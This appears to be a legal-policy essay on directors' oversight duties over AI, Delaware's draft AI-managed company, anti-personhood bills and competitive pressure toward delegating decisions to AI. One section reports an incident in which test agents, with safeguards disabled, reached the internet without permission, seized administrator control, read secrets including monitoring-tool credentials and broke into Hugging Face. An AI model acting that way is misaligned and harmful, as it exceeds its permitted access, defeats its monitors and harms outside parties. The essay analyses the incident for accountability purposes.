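*Are Boards Ready for AI*, from the corporate governance research network ECGI, suggests that AI may also raise so many red flags that boards become paralysed. The number of alerts depends partly on the threshold for raising them. If management sets that threshold, managers again decide how much the board hears about a critical risk. Similar discretion allowed the claim against Teligent's directors to proceed. A shareholder could argue that a threshold set by management is no more a board-level system than a manager's discretion is.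 No court has considered this argument, but a careful board would itself approve the threshold and ask which warnings fall just below it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how these rules might apply. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has described the break-in as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to complete the tests. The company had disabled certain safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities.

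*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) adds that another alert on 5 July showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. Staff made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the break-in followed between 10 and 13 July. OpenAI later acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

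These accounts describe staff decisions and do not establish what OpenAI's directors knew, so they cannot show whether any director breached a duty. They do raise the question of what a board in the same position would have to do.

Keeping models contained is surely mission critical for a company that tests whether they can hack. Before any incident, the board would need a committee responsible for containment and a rule that staff must report every serious containment failure, even one they think they have fixed. Directors would then have learned of the unauthorised internet access in May about six weeks before the break-in. They could have asked who had the authority to stop a test and whether that person was under pressure to finish it.

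If a board had no such arrangements, shareholders could bring the kind of claim that succeeded at an early stage against Blue Bell and in the first Boeing case. If the arrangements existed and the on-call staff misjudged an alert, the directors would probably be safe. The hardest case would be a board that had heard about the events of 5 July and allowed the tests to resume. A shareholder would say that agents which had already taken over one system were plainly going to take over another. The directors would reply that staff had responded, that no outsider had yet been harmed, and that the tests were run to find risks such as an escape. The directors might well win under the 2026 Boeing ruling.

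The directors' position would change once the company knew that its agents had attacked someone else. According to Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July but did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and found a last one still running on 29 July. A board that learned of such an attack would need to meet at once, find out which models were still running and set the conditions for restarting testing. It should also get an account of the attack from someone other than the team that ran the tests.

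The directors could not assume the company's own monitoring was reliable either. Sabin reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. If agents can access the tool that monitors them, a board needs to know whether the tool's records are still reliable.

The board would also need to hear from staff who disagree with management. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a public dispute over the dismissal of three employees involved in the investigation. Nguyen and colleagues say the three had raised alarms about internal processes, while OpenAI has defended itself in a memo and a public statement. A board would not have to assume the employees were right, but if it heard only management's explanation, it could not tell whether the company had lost some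 of the people most likely to warn the board.

Hacking into another company's computers is normally a crime, but it is less clear whether this break-in was illegal, because many such laws require intent and courts have not settled whose intent counts when an agent does something nobody told it to do. Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents rogue and want investigators to concentrate on the people who set the agents' goals and safeguards. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a California court for an order against OpenAI and four other AI developers over incidents of this kind. The plaintiffs are advocacy groups, not shareholders, so the case does not directly test directors' duties. But if the court finds the conduct unlawful, it will be much harder for any AI developer's board to treat the next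 escape as a mere business risk.

Even then, the directors would not have to prevent a second break-in. If they had paid for stronger controls, received regular reports on them and believed the controls worked, the Boeing ruling would probably protect the directors if the controls failed. A board that restarted the same tests with the same controls, knowing how the last ones had ended, would seriously risk a finding of bad faith.

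### Pressure from investors

Shareholders who vote against a director do not have to prove bad faith, so investors can object to uses of AI that are lawful but unsafe. Many large investors take advice from proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at company meetings. Glass Lewis, one of the largest, says in its 2026 guidelines, quoted by Akin, that all companies that develop or use AI "should provide clear disclosure concerning the role of the board" in overseeing it. It also says companies should explain how they keep directors fully informed about AI and should consider adopting strong internal frameworks that include ethical questions.

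This goes further than Delaware law in one respect, since it applies to every company that uses AI, whether or not the AI is mission critical. But it mostly concerns disclosure. A company could satisfy much of it by naming a committee and describing the directors' training, without revealing whether anyone had checked what its monitoring software misses.

In December 2025 an advisory committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, recommended that companies disclose how they define AI and what the board does, if anything, to oversee its use. Companies would also describe how they use AI and what effect it has, if this is material to investors. The recommendation is not binding, but if a board publicly claims to review its AI systems every quarter, shareholders could compare that claim with the board's minutes.

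## Laws that would permit or forbid companies run by AI

The duties of care, loyalty and oversight bind the directors of corporations, but most Delaware companies are not corporations. The usual alternative is the limited liability company (LLC), which protects its owners from its debts as a corporation does but needs no board. The owners, called members, sign an operating agreement that sets out who runs the business. MGM Law's *The Delaware LLC is Not a Corporation* notes that the agreement may restrict or eliminate the duties of members and managers. The agreement cannot remove a narrow duty to carry it out in good faith.

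An AI system cannot formally manage a Delaware LLC, because the statute reserves that role for a "person". But a sole owner can be the manager and do whatever an AI agent decides, and she has no fellow owners to object. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop, opened in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires the staff. Delaware's LLC law would allow an owner to run such a shop this way.

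### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that the owner could also leave. Suppose a programmer has software that trades internet domain names. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member and adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever the software determines. She transfers the software to the company, along with some money to trade with and an account that pays for the servers. Finally, she resigns, leaving the company with no members.

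The software still has no legal rights, but the company can own the domain names, sign contracts and sue, and no human has a say in what it does. Whether this works depends on the last step, because LLC statutes normally dissolve a company that has gone without members for a set period, which is 90 days in the uniform act that many states have followed. Bayern read this as a default rule that an operating agreement could change, because the act did not list it among the rules that members cannot vary.

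Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who answered Bayern in 2018, did not think the statutes allowed this. The grace period is clearly meant to give a dead owner's heirs time to decide what to do with the business, and a judge would probably not read it as permission for a company that nobody owns. Delaware's statute is especially unhelpful to Bayern because it defines an LLC as having one or more members. An LLC agreement there may lengthen the grace period, but only so that a new member can join. The attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC that abuses its powers.

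Bayern proposes solving the problem of the missing member by having two LLCs own each other, so that each formally has a member. A court might disregard that arrangement too, but no court has ruled on either version.

Government Technology reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks AI probably could not start an LLC because the form still needs some human involvement. That requirement would not stop Bayern's programmer, a human who files the papers herself. If the software then paid the annual tax and kept a registered agent to receive legal papers, the state might not notice for years that the company had no members.

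Few owners would want to take the last step and leave the company, since they would also give up its profits. An owner is much more likely to stay, collect the money and supervise as little as she likes, and this arrangement does not depend on any disputed reading of the law.

Wyoming has gone further than most states in adapting its LLC law to software. Since 2021 it has let an LLC register as a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members coordinate through programs on a blockchain, and declare itself "algorithmically managed". But people must be able to update the programs, and the company dissolves if it does nothing for a year. Under a 2022 amendment, it also dissolves if no human controls it any longer. A separate 2024 statute for nonprofit associations of this kind requires at least 100 members. Quinn notes that several states recognise companies governed by blockchain software,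 but that Delaware's proposal stands out because it would make AI agents themselves the managers.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's proposal began with House Joint Resolution 7, which directed the state's AI commission to work with the secretary of state on a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents, a supervised trial in which companies may do things the law would otherwise restrict. LegiPlex's *Delaware 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* dates the resolution's introduction to 25 June 2025 and its final passage to 23 July. Senator Stephanie Hansen, a member of the commission, said the framework would let the state test such agents "in corporate governance", according to Delaware News. The commission was supposed to produce a bill by January 2026. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported in December that a subcommittee was still refining its ideas,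 and a full draft appeared in June.

Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, according to Quinn, but Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage each AIC, and a single member would own it and take its profits. The member could be a human being or a Delaware company, but not another AIC. During the trial, only companies and other entities could apply, so an individual would have to form an entity first. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, within the statement of purpose it files with the state.

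Suppose the freight company from the earlier examples formed an AIC to run some of its depots and lorries. The AIC would have no board, but the parent would keep its human board, whose directors would still owe the parent's shareholders a duty of oversight.

During the trial, an AIC may test its business only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities, not individuals. The freight AIC could carry goods for a supermarket chain, but an AIC apparently could not sell groceries to a shopper, as Luna's shop might. Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who owns it, that its owner has a liability shield, when the test will end and where to complain. It must also state that Delaware does not endorse it. These disclosures go only to counterparties, so a motorist hit by one of the freight AIC's lorries would not have received them.

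The manager must keep a signed record of every action it takes, and the owner must keep all records of the test for at least two years after it ends. These records should make it easier to establish what the agent did. The draft does not require the agent to record its reasons, which are often what a court would most want to know.

An AIC must also be "adequately capitalized". It must be able to stay in business and pay its debts as they fall due, and it must have enough capital for the kind of business it does. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. The secretary of state would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If the minimum were $250,000, an AIC that owed $1 million would need more than $1.25 million in assets. That margin would cover a lost shipment but not a motorway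 pile-up. Delaware sets no minimum capital for an ordinary LLC.

### Presumed knowledge and intent

Many legal wrongs depend on what someone knew or intended, and it is unclear whether software can know or intend anything in the legal sense. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is normally liable for an employee only if the employee has committed a wrong. So if an AI agent deceives a customer, it may be that nobody has committed fraud.

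Under the draft, an agent and its AIC are presumed to know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. The agent is also presumed to intend its actions and any consequence that an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. If the freight AIC's agent promised a customer a refrigerated lorry that its records listed as broken, the presumption of knowledge would establish the knowledge that a fraud claim requires.

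This presumption could be very broad, because a large model can derive a great deal from its training. A court might presume, for example, that the AIC knew of a chemical hazard that no human haulier had heard of. The draft does not explain what evidence would rebut either presumption, and neither covers the owner.

### Who owes duties in an AIC

A corporation's directors owe it fiduciary duties, but in an AIC the draft puts those duties on the owner, or member, who owes the AIC loyalty and care. The draft mentions no fiduciary duties for the manager, which has to follow the operating agreement and the statute and record what it does.

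A court might still find that an AI manager owes the AIC some duties. Under the draft, the manager is an agent of the AIC and general principles of law fill any gaps, and human agents owe loyalty to those they act for. But an AI manager has nothing to pay damages with, and only the member may sue in the AIC's name, so a claim for breach of duty would require the member, as owner, to sue its own software.

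The owner's duties are nearly as hard to enforce. If the freight company neglected its AIC, the claim would belong to the AIC, and the freight company would decide whether to bring it. The AIC has no other shareholders to file a derivative suit, though a bankruptcy trustee might be able to sue if the AIC failed. Otherwise, the duties matter mainly because an AIC need not reimburse its owner for claims arising from the owner's breach.

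The draft largely avoids the question of whether a machine can be loyal by placing the duties on the human side. But that side will usually be another company, acting through an individual it names as its representative, and the draft gives this individual no duties of their own. The only person it requires to be present is an officer or manager of the registered agent, who must generally be at the office during business hours.

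### What the owner controls and when it pays

The owner keeps considerable power. It chooses the agent and may change the agent's structure, abilities and training without amending the operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of them stays accurate. It can read every record, change the AIC's purpose and dissolve the AIC at any time. Applicants must swear that they can switch the agent off. Under the tests Delaware courts apply to corporations, this would be delegation rather than abdication, because the owner can take everything back.

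Under the June draft, only the owner may start a suit to enforce the AIC's rights. This gives the owner more power over lawsuits than the bill's supporters suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file lawsuits.

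However, the owner has little obligation to use these powers. The draft defines an AI agent as one that works "without routine human supervision or intervention". The owner's main legal reason to pay attention is that its protection from liability is limited.

Zeberkiewicz describes that protection as the reason a company would apply. An owner does not have to pay an AIC's debts merely because it owns the AIC. It is also not liable for the agent's acts under agency law, provided that the AIC was adequately capitalised when the agent acted. The owner loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or if it allowed the AIC to do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose.

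These exceptions are wider than they sound. The draft counts a violation as willful even if the violator did not know that the law prohibited the conduct but should have. A corporate director who should have known about a problem but did not is normally safe from an oversight claim, because she did not act in bad faith, but an equally careless AIC owner might not be safe. However, the owner must have "used" the AIC to break the law. If the agent decided by itself to schedule drivers beyond the legal limit, it is unclear whether an owner that paid no attention "used" the AIC in this sense.

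The draft also seems to contradict itself on liability. An owner must add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the AIC's creditors may enforce this obligation. Suppose one of the freight AIC's lorries causes $5 million in injuries, far more than the AIC owns. The AIC would then no longer be adequately capitalised. Read literally, the draft would let the victims make the freight company add capital until the AIC could pay them, so limited liability would give the freight company very little protection. But another section provides that an owner is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution". A court would have to choose between the two sections or reconcile them.

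Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton also questions whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection. The protection is also doubtful because the draft leaves owners liable for their own conduct under other law, so a victim could sue the freight company for carelessly training or choosing the agent.

### Admission, suspension and expiry

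A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies to admit. The secretary of state would chair it, and the attorney general, the chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the AI commission would also have seats, or could send someone in their place. The governor would appoint four other members and the secretary of state two, and each could dismiss their own appointees at will. The chief justice's seat is awkward because the Court of Chancery would hear all disputes about an AIC's authorised transactions, and appeals from that court go to the Supreme Court.

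Applicants list the Delaware rules they want the committee to waive. The agency that administers a rule can veto the waiver, and criminal and consumer protection laws always apply. Members of the AI commission told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which rules applicants would ask to escape. The committee normally has only 30 days to assess an agent that will run a business largely unsupervised and reach a decision, which no court can review.

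The secretary of state could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved on reasonable grounds to believe that the owner is breaking the rules, is about to break them, or is harming the state's residents. The owner could appeal to the committee but not to a court. A creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that lacks capital, acts unlawfully or departs from its purpose. Delaware's corporate statute gives no official a comparable power to shut down a company's AI agent immediately.

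But these controls are temporary. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that if AI agents prove beneficial and responsible, she wants to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into the state's ordinary law. The bill has two chapters, one for the sandbox and one for the AIC. The committee, the disclosures and the power of immediate suspension are in the sandbox chapter. If the legislature kept only the AIC chapter, the liability shield, the capital rules, the activity records and the court's power to dissolve an AIC would remain, but the state would no longer choose who could form one.

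Each test may last up to 24 months and the sandbox up to 30, and the whole Act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. The state may take up to six months to open the sandbox. If it takes all six, the sandbox and the Act will end together, six months before the committee's final report is due. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise legislators a full record on which to decide, but in that case the legislators might have to decide without the report.

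### The argument over the AIC

Supporters argue that AI agents are already doing business and that the law should make them visible. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the proposal, told a meeting in June 2026 that Morgan Stanley was giving agents access to stock trading platforms. He said it was unclear who was accountable when such agents went wrong. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that a legal entity would be a defined target for damages and would make an agent's conduct traceable. Without one, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

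Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez both have an interest in the plan. Nay founded Norm Ai, the company that leads the public-private partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez's office would run the sandbox, as The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed out. She has also told the AI commission that a new type of company would bring in revenue for Delaware, which gets about a third of its budget from company taxes and fees.

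The argument about offshore agents is not very persuasive, because the sandbox is voluntary and someone who wants to run an anonymous agent is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the attorney general. The claim that nobody is accountable now is also too strong. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents*, AI agents are not legal persons anywhere, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. On that view, an AIC would protect an owner who would otherwise have to pay.

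But an owner can already run an agent through an ordinary LLC and get a similar shield, without having to hold minimum capital, keep activity records or face presumptions about what the agent knew. An AIC would leave its customers and victims better off than such an LLC would. *How to Count AIs* proposes a similar form, an "A-corp" that humans own and AI systems run. This would help with the problem of telling AI systems apart, because the company would remain the defendant whichever model managed it.

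An owner might choose the stricter form because they want Delaware to waive a rule, or because they doubt that an LLC's liability shield would hold if software made all the decisions. Unless one of these reasons is strong, the sandbox may attract few applicants, or mainly those whose plans look riskiest without it.

Critics mostly object to the shield. Jenkins asks why anyone would want a legal entity designed to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked too generous and its justification was undeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz answered "fair enough" but said he did not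 believe a company would do that. The draft excludes only banking, so other laws or the committee would have to prevent such uses.

Much of this dispute depends on the minimum capital amount, which the draft leaves blank. If the secretary of state required enough capital or insurance to cover the harm an AIC could plausibly cause, the shield would cost victims little. A nominal amount would let owners keep the profits from a dangerous agent while outsiders bore most of the losses.

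Quinn also raises a concern about secrecy. Records that companies submit to the sandbox would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, and the committee would not have to publish anything before its final report. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say the sandbox is meant to test AI commerce "in daylight", but mainly officials would be able to see the tests.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents on the sandbox plan's safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. In April, the billionaire Mark Cuban had posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, and Meyer had replied "On it!" with a link to the plan.

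### Bills against AI managers

Some legislators want to prohibit what Delaware would allow. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity and would void any such appointment. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people from using "the AI did it" as a legal defence, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page still showed the bill in committee in April 2026, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass by the end of the year. The Missouri Senate's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (SB 859), as introduced by Senator Moon for the 2026 session, contained almost the same ban.

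Both bills would also deny AI systems legal personhood. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee already have laws denying AI personhood, but these do not mention holding corporate office. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a "person" in 2023, and Tennessee has done the same. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather.

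These laws would make it harder to argue that an AI system can fill an office that a statute reserves for a "person". They would probably not stop a Delaware AIC from doing business in those states, because the company, not the AI agent, would be the legal person. The Delaware draft calls the agent a person only in references to the manager.

The Ohio and Missouri bans would go further, since they apply to office as well as personhood. But a ban on titles does not prevent AI from doing the work. Morrison Foerster reports that Delaware has had such a ban in health care since April 2026, under which no nonhuman entity may hold a licence as a nurse or physician or use those titles. If the freight company were based in Ohio, it could easily avoid the Ohio ban by appointing a human manager who approved whatever the agent proposed. The words "similar role" might cover an agent with formal authority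 of its own, but the bill only makes the appointment void and sets no penalty for it.

It is also unclear whether the Ohio bill's ban would apply to companies from other states. The bill covers "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", but under the internal affairs rule an Ohio court would normally apply Delaware law to decide who may manage a Delaware company.

Ohio's liability rules could matter more. The bill makes the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm the AI causes, and it defines an owner to include anyone who controls or deploys the system, which would seem to cover the owner of an AIC. If the freight AIC's lorry injured someone in Ohio, the victim would sue the parent under this clause, and the parent would reply that the Delaware draft makes Delaware law govern whether an owner must pay an AIC's debts. The courts would have to decide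 which state's rule applied.

The Ohio bill would also require owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, whatever title the system held. Failure to supervise it adequately could count as negligence, which is much easier to prove than the bad faith that Delaware requires for an oversight claim against directors. A court could ask what the freight company's human manager did before approving the agent's proposals, and whether anyone was really supervising it. However, the company would pay the damages, and its directors would still answer to shareholders only under the law of the state where it was incorporated.

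## Who enforces these duties and whether they hold when delegation pays

The Delaware draft and the Ohio bill deal with who may manage a company and who pays for the harm it does. Neither addresses why a company would hand decisions to AI, which is that doing so may be profitable. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could then push people out of most decisions, even if nobody intends it.

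### The argument from competition

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at choosing investments and suppliers and allocating resources. A company that lets such a system decide will have lower costs or better products than one whose managers check everything. The cautious company loses customers and investors until it copies its rivals or fails. Each of these choices makes business sense, but together they lead to an economy that people no longer direct.

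Two other pressures speed this up. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Once managers expect AI to take over a task, they also have less reason to train people for it. The freight company in the earlier examples might stop hiring planners before its agent could do all their work, and would then depend on the agent even more.

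The argument is strongest for decisions that a company makes thousands of times a day, such as setting freight rates. Boards vote far less often, and if a freight company's directors take two weeks over a merger that a rival's AI agent could approve in an hour, the delay will seldom lose the deal. Competition puts much more pressure on directors to follow an AI system's advice than to give up their formal role. If the system's recommendations earned more than the directors' own choices year after year, shareholders would press the directors to stop overruling it, but they would have little reason to object to the directors' vote itself.

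*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Companies might interrupt this themselves if a few of them failed because of their AI systems' mistakes, since human checks would then start to look profitable. But competition does little about rare disasters that mostly harm other people, because it corrects only mistakes that are frequent enough to notice and that hurt the company itself.

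### A gamble that pays for shareholders

Suppose the freight company is worth $1 billion and gives its agent control of strategy, including which chemicals it carries and through which cities. The agent adds $20 million a year to profits, but each year there is a 1% chance that its choices lead to a chemical disaster costing $3 billion. The company can pay $1 billion before it runs out of money, and its shareholders do not have to pay the other $2 billion, which falls on the victims, their insurers and taxpayers.

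A 1% chance of losing $1 billion costs the shareholders an average of $10 million a year, which is less than they gain.

| | Gain per year | Average loss per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million gain |
| A director who owns 0.1% of the shares | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 gain |
| People outside the company | None | $20 million | $20 million loss |
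| Shareholders and outsiders together | $20 million | $30 million | $10 million loss |

The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90%. In that case the company earns an extra $200 million, and the plan looks like a success.

A director might also lose her reputation and her board seat after a disaster, but she could lose the seat sooner if the company's profits fell behind its rivals'. The threat of damages adds little, since shareholders would have to prove bad faith. Even in the first Boeing case, insurers paid the whole settlement.

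If competing hauliers all adopted similar agents, they might cut prices until their customers received the entire $20 million. Each company's shareholders would then be $10 million a year worse off on average than if nobody had delegated, because they would still bear their part of the risk. But a company that went back to human planners would lose $20 million a year, so a board serving its own shareholders would keep the agent.

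Strine rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has paid everyone else with a claim on it. Companies pay out profits all the time, and investors often recover all their capital from businesses that never compensate for the harm they cause. In the example, the freight company could pay out ten years of extra profit before the disaster, and the victims would probably never recover that money.

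### Who could sue, and when

Suppose the agent's contract breaches section 141(a) of the DGCL because the board cannot take its authority back. In years without a disaster, a derivative suit for damages would fail because the company has made money and has no loss to recover. *Grimes* allows a shareholder to sue directly for a declaration that the contract is invalid, but if she owned 1% of the shares, winning would cost her an average of $100,000 a year.

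A shareholder might still sue, because Delaware courts can award fees to lawyers whose suits change a company's conduct, even if the company recovers no money. Lawyers therefore have a reason to look for such cases even when their clients own few shares. The shareholders' lawyers in the Facebook case earned their fees this way. If a listed Delaware company disclosed a contract that gave its board's powers to an AI supplier, a lawyer would probably find a shareholder willing to challenge it. A board that habitually followed the AI's advice without a formal agreement would be much safer from such a suit, because there would be no contract to challenge.

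After a disaster, the company would have lost $1 billion, and its shareholders or a bankruptcy trustee would have a strong reason to sue the directors. Creditors of an insolvent Delaware company, including people with injury claims against it, can also sue on its behalf. But all of these plaintiffs would be enforcing the company's rights, so if the company had a typical exculpation clause, they would need to show disloyalty or bad faith.

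Rhee, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists four forms of corporate bad faith: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of the law, failure of oversight, and waste of company assets. A lawful risk that the board had considered and expected to be profitable would not normally fit any of them, and the 2026 Boeing ruling makes a claim over business risk even harder. The claim would be stronger if the directors had known the contract gave away powers that the DGCL reserves for them.

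The directors owe no fiduciary duty to people who live along the lorries' routes. Those people can sue the company for their injuries, but it cannot pay them in full. If they bought shares after the disaster, they still could not bring a derivative suit over it, because section 327 of the DGCL requires the plaintiff to have been a shareholder at the time of the events. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against the interests of others, but section 367 allows only shareholders with a minimum stake to enforce that duty.

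Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers. Revocation would be an extreme response to a profitable company's badly drafted AI contract, and it would punish employees and shareholders along with the board.

### Claims that need no loss

A shareholder who disputes the board's power does not have to show that the company lost money. She can ask a court to declare that an arrangement deprives the directors of their judgment, or that a merger is invalid because the board never properly approved it. She could also challenge the election of an AI system as a director. The company could not defeat any of these claims by showing that its profits had risen.

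However, a board can often repair the fault. Under *Tex. Bus. Orgs. Code Section 21.901*, a "defective corporate act" includes a transaction within a company's powers that lacked proper authorisation. A Texas company may ratify such an act, and Delaware has a similar procedure. If the freight company's agent bought a depot without authority, the directors could meet the next day and approve the purchase. The business judgment rule would normally protect that vote.

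A board probably could not use ratification to make software a director, because the company had no power to elect software to the board. A later vote by the directors also could not change the fact that an agent had been making the company's decisions for years.

### Subsidiaries and founders

Enforcement is weakest when everyone who could sue wants the delegation. In a wholly owned subsidiary, the parent is the only shareholder, and Delaware law expects the subsidiary's directors to manage it for the parent's benefit. The parent is unlikely to sue them for following its instructions. The parent's shareholders can sue over what their own board did, but they may know little about a decision that an agent made in a subsidiary two levels down.

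Strine would address this through liability for injuries. If an entity had no human fiduciaries, he would go up the chain of ownership to a well-funded company with human investors and a human governing body, and hold that company liable. If it could not pay for the harm, he would make its individual investors pay. In the freight example, shareholders would then bear an average loss of $30 million a year for a gain of $20 million, so they would want the board to refuse the plan.

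A founder with most of the votes can replace directors who disagree with her. Outside shareholders can still sue, but a founder who sincerely trusts an AI system with the company is not enriching herself at their expense, so courts would not apply the strict review they use for self-dealing. They would apply it if she had the company buy its AI from another business she owned, because she would then be on both sides of the deal.

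Delaware loosened this review in March 2025 through a statute known as SB 21. A controlling shareholder now includes someone with at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to match the power of a majority owner. Before SB 21, the controller generally needed approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders to avoid having to prove in court that the deal was fair. Either approval is now enough unless the controller is taking the company private, which still requires both. If the parties follow the procedure, a court cannot block the deal or award damages for breach of fiduciary duty.

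The committee must have at least two members. They must know the material facts about the deal, have the power to reject it, and act in good faith and without gross negligence. Their approval protects a founder's AI contract from many lawsuits, but it still requires human directors to examine the contract. SB 21 protects only against claims for breach of fiduciary duty, so a shareholder could probably still argue that the contract took away the board's power under section 141(a), whoever had approved it.

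### Competition for companies

A company that dislikes Delaware's rules can move its legal home to another state without moving its staff. Interest in moving grew after early 2024, when the Court of Chancery cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas that June. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, mostly for Nevada or Texas, and five that moved in. The US had about 3,600 listed companies of that size in June 2026, so the number that left is small.

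But the companies that leave may be among the first to delegate to AI. Foley, a law firm, reports that most of the companies that proposed leaving between January 2024 and March 2026 were technology businesses led or controlled by their founders. Dell Technologies moved to Texas in June 2026, when Michael Dell held 78% of its votes. Samsara, a software company, moved to Nevada by written consent, without a vote at a shareholder meeting. Shareholders sometimes refuse, as at Archer Aviation, where only 31% supported a move to Texas.

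Figures for new listings are harder to interpret. Analysis Group puts Delaware's share of large US initial public offerings at 77% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. *DExit* (2026) cites a count by the investment bank Houlihan Lokey of just under 62% for 2025. Analysis Group leaves out companies worth $250 million or less, which may explain part of the difference. By value, Delaware's share in early 2026 was only 7%, because SpaceX went public as a Texas company valued at $1.77 trillion.

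Texas attracts companies partly by making directors harder to sue. A 2025 statute, SB 29, lets listed Texas companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of the shares, for bringing a derivative suit. Several shareholders may combine their holdings to reach the minimum, according to the law firm Sidley.

Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) describes the first test of the rule. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares, sued its directors. Southwest had adopted the 3% threshold, so he needed about 14.7 million shares to sue. A federal court in Texas dismissed his case in March 2026. He had also argued that the directors breached their duties by adopting the threshold. According to The Texas Lawbook, the judge held that this claim was also derivative, so the threshold barred it too.

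At most large companies, only big investment managers own 3% of the shares, and they seldom bring derivative suits. Lawyers who would have represented a small shareholder in Delaware must assemble a much larger group of clients in Texas. The threshold does not apply to a shareholder's own claims, so a challenge to the board's legal power to hire an AI agent might proceed. But the ruling on Southwest's threshold suggests a Texas court might classify that challenge as derivative too.

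Gibson Dunn (2026), which advised ExxonMobil on its move to Texas, defends the reforms because they give directors certainty about the standard they must meet, whichever judge hears the case. It also stresses that companies may choose whether to adopt a threshold. Certainty helps an honest board, which may otherwise turn down good risks for fear of a lawsuit. The freedom to choose is less reassuring, because Southwest's directors made the choice themselves by changing the bylaws.

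Reincorporating in another state can also affect disputes over earlier events. Katten's *Texas Forum Bylaw Clauses* reports that in April 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery enforced a Texas company's bylaw requiring shareholders to bring certain internal claims in Texas, even though the events in dispute took place while the company was still incorporated in Delaware.

### Whether a costly rule would survive

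SB 21 was largely a response to this competition. Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state in the case that followed, says the legislature acted amid fears that companies would leave, and that the bill's supporters wanted to protect Delaware's position and its revenue from company fees. The Senate passed the bill by 20 votes to none and the House by 32 to seven, exceeding the two-thirds of each house's members needed for any change to Delaware's general corporate law.

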